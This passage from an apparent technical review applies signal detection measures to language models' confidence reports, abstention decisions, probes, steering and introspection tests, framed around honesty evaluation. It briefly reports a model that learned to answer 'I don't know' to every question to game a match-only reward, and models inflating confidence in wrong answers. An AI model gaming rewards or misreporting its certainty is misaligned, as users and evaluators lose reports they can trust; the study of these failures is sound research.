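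A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a multiplier of 1 on confidence. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma hardly abstained under the original wording until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's result shows how it behaves with a favourable prompt.

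The paper interprets the results as a change in the decision rule that leaves confidence essentially unchanged. This is plausible, but the main confidence measure comes from the first round, before any threshold was mentioned, so the threshold could not have affected it. By the time the researchers measured confidence again in the last phase, the threshold had already affected it.

### Stated confidence predicts abstention better than accuracy

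In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence, with no indication that they would later be able to abstain. Each model then saw its own answer again, now fixed, and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

For each confidence score, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting this decision and another for predicting whether the answer was right. With ratings in words, the AUROC for the decision was higher by a median of 0.13 across eight combinations of model and question set. With numerical ratings, the median difference was 0.20, and with token probabilities it was 0.02.

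Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, if the model abstained whenever that estimate was low. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence explained by token probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Stated confidence therefore seems to include a willingness to commit to an answer that is largely unrelated to whether the answer is right. Agreement between a model's ratings and its abstentions is thus weak evidence that either one distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

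### Putting the penalty in the question

Benchmarks usually give 0 points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose adding a confidence target to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0.

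The penalty makes the target the best threshold. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

The earlier example of 1,000 answers rated from 1 to 4 shows how the threshold should move. From the lowest rating to the highest, the share of right answers is 27%, 54%, 74% and 88%.

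| Target | Penalty | Answers worth giving | Score with the best threshold | Score if the model answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All | 600 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Rated 2 or higher | 300 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 3 | Rated 4 | 108 | −600 |
| 0.9 | 9 | None | 0 | −3,000 |

The evidence is the same in every row, so only the criterion should change. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and suggest checking for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets.

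### Larger penalties, same behaviour

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties of up to 100 points. In the prompt, they stated the scoring rule, allowed the model to abstain, and asked for its confidence along with its answer. The questions came from school maths (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

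Average stated confidence, its calibration and how well it ranked answers all stayed about the same as the penalty rose. The paper's abstract describes this as a failure to take the penalty into account, while its appendix calls it desirable. The appendix is right by the rule from the human experiments, because a penalty doesn't change the probability that an answer is correct.

The models failed at deciding when to answer. They barely abstained more often, even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice for most questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

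Overconfidence can explain only some of this. A model that is 95% sure should answer at any penalty below 19. But GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence on the hardest questions was 51%, so it should have abstained on many of them even at modest penalties. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the choice its stated confidence implied only 19% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then applied the best threshold directly to the stated confidences. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised all ten models' scores at high penalties. GPT-5-nano's score, divided by one plus the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. The improvement is weaker evidence of useful confidence than it seems, because all ten scores were still negative, and a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero.

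Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found similar results with 11 frontier models and penalties for wrong answers ranging from 1 to 100. Abstention rates stayed close to zero on school maths, medical and science questions.

A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with GPT-4o's response to stated thresholds. GPT-4o received the threshold as a percentage, while the models in the penalty experiments had to work it out from the scoring rule and then apply it. In an earlier study cited in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score, which supports this explanation. They also refused more often as the penalty grew, so models aren't always insensitive to penalties.

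The wording of the prompt may affect abstention more than the size of the penalty does. The same paper cites work in which an instruction to abstain had the larger effect. An evaluator should therefore keep the instruction to abstain the same at every penalty, including zero.

### Training a model to follow the target

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts that stated both the target and the matching penalty, but its rate of wrong answers still hardly depended on the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces this to a step in the training algorithm.

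The algorithm samples several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are right and half are wrong. At a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1. At a target of 0.9, they are 1 and −9, but after the subtraction and division they are again 1 and −1. The larger penalty makes a difference only if the sample contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

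He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to stop the largest penalties from dominating training. This doesn't change the best threshold, because all rewards for a given target shrink by the same factor.

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

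This looks like a criterion shift. When the model had to answer every question, it got 57.4% of the pooled questions right. If its underlying answers were the same at every target, the percentages above imply that the criterion rises from about −1.0 at the low target to 0.1 at the high one, while d′ falls from about 1.5 to 1.3. Rounding alone could produce that difference in d′.

Applying an external cutoff to the confidence a model states can also provide this control. He et al. trained a model to state its confidence and compared this approach with their own method, which trains a model to follow targets. The 30-billion-parameter versions had similar error rates when they answered the same share of questions. But the stated confidences came only in steps of 0.1, so moving the cutoff from 0.81 to 0.89 would have changed nothing. The model trained on targets responded to much smaller changes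 in its target.

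## What changes inside the model when its stated confidence changes?

When a cautious prompt lowers a model's confidence reports but not their AUROC, researchers can't tell from the reports alone whether the threshold rose or the evidence fell equally for every answer. If they can run the model themselves, they can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. A prompt that changes only the reporting step should not change the activations that carry evidence about the answer.

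Researchers mainly use three methods to study what changes inside a model when its stated confidence changes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict something such as whether an answer is right. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations while the model runs, to test whether the output changes. Causal patching copies activations from one run into the same place in another, to test whether the information there affects the output.

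### Stated confidence depends on a step after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to choose one of ten confidence phrases. A line break separated the answer from the request for a rating. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so Gemma processed the line break without access to any mention of confidence.

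Steering at the line break still changed the rating. To get the steering pattern, the researchers averaged the model's activations over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the pattern did not simply reflect correctness. Adding the pattern raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, while the same intervention one token later had no effect.

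In a patching experiment, replacing the answer with averaged activations pushed confidence down to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. In swaps between questions, line-break activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, even though its question and answer had not changed.

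A probe at the line break accounted for about three quarters of the variation in stated confidence (R² of about 0.75). A probe at the colon just before the answer accounted for only about a fifth (R² of about 0.2), and none of the interventions there affected stated confidence. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the model has not yet processed the answer it will rate when it reaches the colon.

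These results bear on an old debate about human confidence. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same evidence that produced the answer, as it does for the ideal observer used to define meta-d′. A language model's stated confidence would then be a readout of the answer's token probabilities. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, so a system can recognize that an answer is wrong after committing to it.

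Kumaran and colleagues favour the second-order account. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. The total of 48% is well below the 75% above, apparently because the two analyses tuned their regressions differently, so 38% is probably an underestimate. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, while the average token log-probability reached about 0.75, so a separate evaluation isn't necessarily a better one.

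If the second-order account is right, the evidence behind the ratings might change even if the answers stay the same, because a prompt could change how the model evaluates the same answer. The instruction's position then matters a great deal. A cautious instruction placed after the answer cannot change the activations at the line break, so its whole effect must arise later. An instruction at the start of the conversation could act at either stage.

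Even an effect that arises later may not be a threshold shift, because later tokens can also draw on the answer directly. When the researchers blocked all access to the answer's last token, half of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break use that token, 20% changed, so some of the information must reach the rating by other routes. In Magistral Small, which reasons before answering, averaging out the line-break activations did not change the ratings, probably because the reasoning text carried the same information.

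The experiments did not test instructions to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently", and they leave open whether such instructions would act at the line break or just before the model states its rating.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of information in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. They fitted another to predict the confidence it stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. (These ratings are therefore forecasts, not judgments of a finished answer.)

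The weights of each probe define a direction in activation space. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe reached an R² of 0.55 and the confidence probe reached 0.85, but the cosine similarity between their directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

That figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar got more convincing evidence by removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe could still predict stated confidence with 96% to 99% of its original R². When they removed the confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its R².

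The relationship also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar calculated the two directions from differences in average activations, the similarity between the directions reached +0.26 with a prompt for a rating alone and −0.63 with a prompt for a rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But the second prompt puts the rating before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

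The steering experiments used 11 prompts, ranging from a neutral one to one that described the model as "extremely uncertain" about its abilities. One of them is nearly the same as the very cautious SteerConf prompt. The steering pattern is the average activations behind high ratings minus the average activations behind low ratings, calculated for each question and then averaged across questions. The table shows average stated confidence on maths problems at different steering strengths.

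| Model | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 51% | 57% | 65% | 65% | 89% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 29% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 36% | 49% | 66% | 82% | 84% | 93% |

The response is roughly linear, though Qwen's range was much narrower on trivia (46% to 68%). Adding the same pattern on every question looks like a direct way to move the criterion. Miao and Ungar measured average confidence under steering and, in a separate experiment, calibration and error scores. They did not measure AUROC under steering, so we don't know whether the questions kept their order from least to most confident as overall confidence rose and fell.

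That separate experiment adjusted the steering for each question, pushing the stated confidence towards a probe's estimate of the model's chance of success. This cut Mistral's ECE from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. Any gain in discrimination would have come from the probe's estimates, which the researchers fed into the reports from outside.

Kumaran found a similar separation in Gemma 4 31B. One probe, applied just after the model answered, predicted whether the model would later give that answer to a user or withhold it, with an AUROC of about 0.94. A second probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the two kinds of information lay in roughly perpendicular directions. The model's stated and token-probability confidence together predicted correctness about as well as the second probe, so there was little sign of evidence about correctness that those scores missed.

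### Components that raise confidence in the model's own answer

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. Each model answered a question, then rated its answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers in the transcript with correct ones and measured the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones. They kept the cases where this preference collapsed after the replacement and traced the connections responsible.

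Removing 3,000 connections from each model, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

The researchers tried other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B to test whether these components respond to truth. In their example, the model had wrongly answered "architect" when asked about Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high ratings | Top ten components shared with the first row |
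|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| True answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 | 7 |

The preference for high ratings fell by similar amounts whether the new answer was true, false or absurd. These components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever the model originally answered, almost regardless of whether that answer is correct.

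Stated confidence as a whole may still depend on correctness, because the researchers deliberately selected wrong answers where substituting the true answer lowered confidence. In other cases the true answer raised confidence. A different set of components caused that increase, and none of its top components were among the original ten.

Weakening the original components greatly improved calibration, but Zhao and colleagues report only ECE and the Brier score, not AUROC. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Accuracy stayed the same because the intervention applied only to the rating step. Since the Brier score got worse even though calibration improved, the reports had probably become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

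### Testing whether a prompt changes only the report

Because the confidence and accuracy directions are separate, a prompt could cause a pure reporting shift by moving activations along the confidence direction only. But a given prompt, such as an instruction about tone, could still move them along both, and Miao and Ungar don't report how their 11 prompts affected the accuracy probe.

An evaluator could test a particular prompt by measuring how well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones before and after the change, then doing the same for the model's stated confidence and comparing the two.

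1. Fix the answers, and place the neutral or cautious instruction before them so that it can affect both stages. Record the stated confidence and the activations just after each answer.
2. Fit a probe to predict correctness from the neutral activations. Without refitting it, calculate its AUROC and average reading under both prompts, on questions that it was not fitted to.
3. Fit a second probe to the cautious activations. If the first probe gets worse but the second does as well as the first did originally, the information is still present in a different form.
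4. Calculate the AUROC of stated confidence under both prompts, using the same questions and the same margin for "no change" as for the probes.

The probe's average reading matters because AUROC stays the same when evidence drops equally for every answer. In the earlier example of a pure shift, c rises by 1.03 standard deviations. If lower evidence caused this, a perfect probe's average reading would fall by the same amount for both right and wrong answers, whereas it would not change if only the threshold moved.

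| Evidence measured by the probes | Stated reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC and average reading steady | Lower, with AUROC steady | The threshold moved |
| AUROC steady, average reading lower | Lower, with AUROC steady | The evidence fell equally for every answer |
| AUROC steady | AUROC higher | The reports reflect more of the existing evidence |
| AUROC higher | AUROC higher | The prompt improved the evidence |
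| AUROC steady | AUROC lower | The reporting step lost information |
| AUROC lower | AUROC lower | The prompt made the evidence worse |

None of the three mechanistic studies makes this comparison. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* comes closest, as it tries to separate changes in confidence from changes in the decision rule, but it studies abstention.

Other researchers have compared probes with stated confidence without changing the tone of the prompt. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 higher for probes than for stated confidence on factual recall and logical reasoning. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg compared the two on the same 842 questions in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). ECE was almost identical, at 0.034 for the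 probe and 0.033 for stated confidence, but the part of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.052 for the probe and 0.032 for stated confidence. These gaps suggest that stated confidence omits some available information, but they don't show what happens when a prompt changes.

The test also needs a control for the wording of the questions. The probes in Ghosh and colleagues' study predicted whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 settings with factual questions, a classifier that used only the words of the question matched or beat the probe at the first layer where it became informative. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt.

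A probe that mainly detects hard questions from their wording is a serious problem for a before-and-after comparison. The questions are the same under both prompts, so the probe's AUROC would stay steady even if the evidence about the answers had changed. An evaluator should report how much the probe adds to a question-only classifier under each prompt. Refitting the probe with shuffled labels also shows how well it can appear to work by chance.

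The average reading of an unchanged probe can also be misleading. In *Not One Belief*, a probe fitted to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers gave higher readings after the user asked the model to answer again, including on 79 of the 80 questions where the answer stayed wrong. The pattern did not hold on new questions for four of the other models, but the Qwen result shows that a higher reading isn't always better evidence that an answer is right.

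### When a probe finds information the model doesn't use

Even a well-controlled probe may detect information that has no effect on the model's reports. Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from activations at positions where steering did not change stated confidence. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that the signal of errors it found in step-by-step reasoning is diagnostic, not causal. If stated confidence depends on other evidence, a steady probe does not show that this other evidence stayed the same. (Whether leaving out unused information counts as dishonesty is a separate question.)

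Causal interventions partly answer this objection. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes steering six models along a direction fitted to predict correctness, and reports an effect specific to that direction of at least four percentage points in each. But the outcome measured was whether the models' answers were right, so the result doesn't show that stated confidence depends on the same information. The missing experiment is to steer along the same direction, keep the answer fixed and measure the change in stated confidence.

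Kumaran and colleagues' swap method could test a cautious prompt more directly. An evaluator would run the same question and answer under both prompts, then copy the line-break activations from the neutral run into the cautious one. If confidence rose towards its neutral level, the prompt would have acted at least partly through what the model had computed by the line break. If confidence stayed low, the prompt probably acted later or by another route. A weak recovery would be hard to interpret, because restoring the line-break activations in the original patching experiment recovered only about a quarter of the lost confidence.

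Even a strong recovery would not show what had changed at the line break. Kumaran's probes just after the answer predicted the decision to commit much better than they predicted correctness, so a cautious prompt could make the model less ready to commit there without changing its evidence that the answer is right. Recording the correctness probe's output in the same runs would help distinguish these two effects.

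## Does the same analysis work for yes-or-no self-reports?

Many self-reports are yes-or-no answers about whether a model knows something, stands by an answer, or wrote a piece of text. Hit rates, false-alarm rates, d′ and c apply to these reports just as they do to ratings. But one yes-or-no question gives only one point on the ROC curve, which is not enough to check the assumptions behind d′.

### A tendency to say yes can look like self-knowledge

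*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* asked three commercial models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answer to each one. The table shows how often a model's yes-or-no reply matched whether its answer was correct, along with the rates and criterion calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
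| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.94 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.68 | −1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.95 | −0.54 |

Gemini has the highest agreement and the lowest d′. A model that always reported knowing the answer would have an agreement equal to its accuracy, so all three would have scored higher on agreement that way. GPT 5.2 and Claude have almost the same d′, but GPT 5.2 reported knowing the answer to 77% of the questions it got wrong, and Claude to 53%.

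Counting false alarms removes this problem only if the evidence for right and wrong answers is equally spread, and a single point isn't enough to check that. An evaluator can get more points by recording the probability of "yes" instead of the word, or by adding a stricter question. Reversing the question, as Dong and colleagues did, also helps detect a preference for the word "yes" itself.

### Keep or withdraw, bet or don't bet

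Clinical personality tests include validity scales, which flag answer sheets too distorted to interpret. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts these scales to language models. Cacioli gave 20 models 524 items and asked them to keep or withdraw each answer and to choose whether to bet that it was correct. Most of his indices are renamed hit and false-alarm rates.

| Index | What it measures | Equivalent | Fails a model if |
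|---|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers kept | F | 0.95 or more |
| Fp | Share of right answers withdrawn | 1 − H | 0.50 or more |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers withdrawn | F − H | Above 0 |
| K | Share of wrong answers bet on | F for the betting question | No rule |
| "F" (not the false-alarm rate) | Withdrawals on items where at least 85% of models kept their answers | None | 0.50 or more |
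| TRIN | Share of the more common response | None | No rule |

In the four models that failed, decisions to keep an answer correlated with correctness at −0.80 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.03 for Gemma 1B, about 0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.05 for Qwen 80B Think. The other sixteen averaged 0.18, and 14 of those correlations were individually significant.

The correlation isn't fully independent of the indices, though Cacioli presents it as an independent check on them. With two yes-or-no variables, the correlation always has the same sign as H − F, so a model fails the RBS rule exactly when its correlation is negative. Three of the four failed that rule, so some of the gap between the groups comes from how he formed them. The rule also doesn't account for chance. Gemma 1B's hit rate was only 0.028 below its false-alarm rate, while in his simulations of random responding the difference had a standard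 deviation of 0.07.

The published indices are enough to calculate d′ and c for several models.

| Model | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.91 | −0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.84 | −1.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.71 | −0.81 |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.90 | −1.23 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.42 | −2.15 |
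| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.52 | −1.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | −0.87 | −3.03 | 0.09 |

Cacioli compares models by H − F and concludes that Haiku, the least accurate of the three Claude models, is the best at monitoring its errors. By d′, Haiku and Opus are nearly equal, and they differ mainly in that Opus keeps almost all its answers. He also says that monitoring collapses from Qwen's Instruct version to its Think version. The d′ values suggest that discrimination fell by about half while the criterion became much more lenient, but Think withdrew at most 14 answers, too few to measure d′ well.

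DeepSeek-R1's reports are highly informative but reversed. Swapping "keep" and "withdraw" would give it a d′ of 3, far above that of any other model in the table. It also bet on 99% of its wrong answers but at most 43% of its right ones. The model may have confused the labels, or they may have been switched when its replies were processed, but Cacioli leaves the cause open.

The screen also passes a simulated model that says "keep" at random 80% of the time, which gives H = F = 0.80 and a d′ of zero. Cacioli considers the pass correct because the bias is mild, and relies on the correlation to identify such a model. Conversely, a very cautious model that kept 40% of its right answers and 2% of its wrong ones would fail for withdrawing too many right answers, despite a d′ of 1.80. The screen is therefore better at detecting extreme criteria than poor discrimination.

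The result can also depend on whether a model is asked before or after it answers. Twelve of the 20 models had inconsistent profiles when they had to commit before answering instead of judging a finished answer. Several models that kept between 40% and 72% of their errors when asked afterwards had a false-alarm rate of 1.00 when asked beforehand.

The two questions could have given two points on each model's ROC curve, because betting on an answer seems to require more evidence than keeping it. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept 80% of its wrong answers but bet on only 32% of them. With the share of correct answers each model bet on, one could estimate the z-ROC slope and check for unequal variance.

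### Training a model to know what it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* also tests whether training can improve these reports. Its method, called ESMA, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights and scores each copy on pairs of questions. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for a yes or no that matches whether the answer was right. The next version of the model moves towards the copies that scored best. (When the researchers rewarded only the match, the model learned to say "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made "no" always correct.)

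Each cell in the table gives the value before and after training.

| Model | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% → 42% | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.93 | −0.11 → 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% → 51% | 0.23 → 0.71 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.87 → −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% → 61% | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.24 → 0.47 | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.37 → −0.40 |
| Gemma3 4B | 47% → 56% | 0.20 → 0.69 | 0.19 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.92 | 0.87 → −0.04 |
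| Llama3.2 3B | 54% → 56% | 0.17 → 0.73 | 0.12 → 0.39 | 0.20 → 0.89 | 1.07 → −0.17 |

Both d′ and yes-bias changed in every model. Four models shifted toward saying yes, and the smallest shifted toward saying no. Among the questions Llama got wrong, the share it claimed to know rose from 12% to 39%, even though its discrimination improved.

A moved threshold doesn't explain the whole gain, because type-2 AUROC, calculated from the probability of "yes" relative to "no", also rose. It went from 0.67 to 0.75 for the 1.5B Qwen model, from 0.60 to 0.75 for the 3B and from 0.68 to 0.75 for the 7B.

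The 1.5B model gives the cleanest comparison because its accuracy hardly changed. Before training, its AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a d′ of 0.63 under equal variance, about three times the 0.20 from its yes-or-no answers. After training, the two d′ values are nearly equal, at 0.96 and 0.93. More than half of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the yes-or-no answers better reflecting information already in the probabilities.

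The improvement doesn't seem limited to familiar topics. The researchers taught the 1.5B model facts about fictional events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

Two other training methods improved the usual scores without a matching gain in d′. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge, raised agreement from 60% to 78%, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. After training, the model answered only 21% of the questions correctly, so saying "no" every time would have produced 79% agreement. Calibration training cut the 1.5B model's ECE from 0.80 to 0.08 but raised d′ only from 0.20 to 0.43.

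### Did the model write this word?

In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory came from outside or from one's own imagination. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested this ability in six open models using word pairs. The prompt either supplied both words or asked the model to invent the second. The model then said whether the second word was "internal" or "external" and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. An "internal" response counts as a hit if the model invented the word and as a false alarm if the prompt supplied it.

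The models judged the source immediately or after a whole list of pairs, with or without feedback on their responses. For the delayed tests, the table gives d′ for the shorter lists and a criterion calculated from average accuracy over all models and list lengths.

| Test | d′ | c | Type-1 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Not interpretable, because every hit rate was 1 | Negative in 8 of 12 cases, zero in the other 4 | Varied only with false alarms |
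| Delayed, no feedback | Near 0 for most models; 2.01 for Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | Near 0.5 for most models; well above it for Llama 3.3 |
| Delayed, with feedback | 2.28 for Llama 3.3; −0.95 for Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | Highest for Llama 3.3; below 0.5 for Gemma 3 12B |

In the immediate test, the model's own word was still in the conversation, and all six models identified it every time. Gemma 3 12B got only 48% of the supplied words right when the steps came in separate turns, but its corrected d′ was about 2.7. When the hit rate is at ceiling, d′ and c both depend only on false alarms, so they can't separate discrimination from bias.

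Feedback on the delayed test raised the average hit rate from 38% to 57% and the false-alarm rate from 24% to 44%. Calculated from these averages, d′ falls from 0.42 to 0.33 and c falls by half a standard deviation, so the averages alone look mostly like a criterion shift. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that feedback did more than shift the criterion, which is true of individual models, since Llama improved and Gemma's answers became reversed.

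For the immediate test, Ranjan and colleagues calculated the type-2 AUROC of the source judgments from supplied words only and found values from 0.49 to 0.97. Including the models' own words would have confounded the measure, because those judgments were always right but received lower confidence on average (5.51 against 5.77). Suppose a model always gives 5 to its own words and 6 to supplied ones, and gets half of the supplied words right. Its confidence doesn't distinguish right from wrong judgments of supplied words, so the AUROC should be 0.5. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of word would lower it to 0.17, because every correct judgment of the model's own words has lower confidence than every error.

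The delayed test does pool both kinds of words. With feedback, Llama's source judgments improved, but its type-2 AUROC was only 0.34. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this low value to different confidence levels for the two sources, so it need not mean a severe loss of self-knowledge. Among supplied words alone, Llama's confidence tracked correctness better with feedback than without. Each short test had only five words of each kind, so even a perfect score gives a d′ of only 2.77 after the log-linear correction, and Llama's 2.28 was already close to that maximum.

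### Detecting a planted concept

Researchers can also create the internal event that a model is asked to report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding a pattern of activity for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations, then asking the model whether it notices an injected thought. Trials without an injection show how often the model says yes anyway.

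In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts while a model processed an earlier part of the conversation, then removed them before asking the model about them. In some trials, the prompt included a document arguing that language models can introspect. The rates below are average probabilities of "yes". Llama's hit rate is calculated from its published accuracy and false-alarm rate.

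| Model | Document | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | No | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Qwen 32B | Yes | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| Llama 70B | Yes | 73% | 97% | −1.27 | −1.24 |

With the document added, Llama said yes more often when no concept had been planted than when one had. Counting only hits would hide this and make Llama look much better than Qwen at noticing planted concepts. Without the document, Llama's hit rate had been about 50 points above its false-alarm rate, so the text that helped Qwen ruined Llama's reports. The content of the added text didn't always matter. When Qwen was asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless Latin filler raised the average of its accuracies on trials with and without an injection from 68% to 84%.

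A large rise in detection can also be a criterion shift. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing a direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The paper interprets this as better access to an ability the model already had. The new rates give a d′ of 1.81. If the true original false-alarm rate was 0.1%, the original d′ was 1.85, and the intervention made the model more likely to say yes without improving its discrimination.

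A false-alarm rate is informative only if the trials with nothing planted resemble those with a planted concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B with images. The model detected 44.7% of concepts planted while it viewed a blank grey image, and gave only three false alarms in 972 trials with nothing planted. With a reworded prompt and pictures of objects, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures, again with nothing planted. Testing with blank images alone would have missed these false alarms, in which the model reported associations with the picture, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

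Even well-matched trials can't rule out that the injection itself makes the model say yes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* checked this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers from Claude Opus 4.1. But *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found a large increase on absurd questions closer in subject to the injection question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found shifts of up to 26 percentage points on questions involving common misconceptions. The largest shift on the injection question with the same framing was 39 points.

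A model's stated confidence may be informative even when its yes-or-no answer never changes. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found that none of their yes-or-no reports beat chance. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer every time, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. But its stated confidence in that answer was lower on trials with altered activations, and separated them from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647.

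## What would each result mean for an honesty evaluation?

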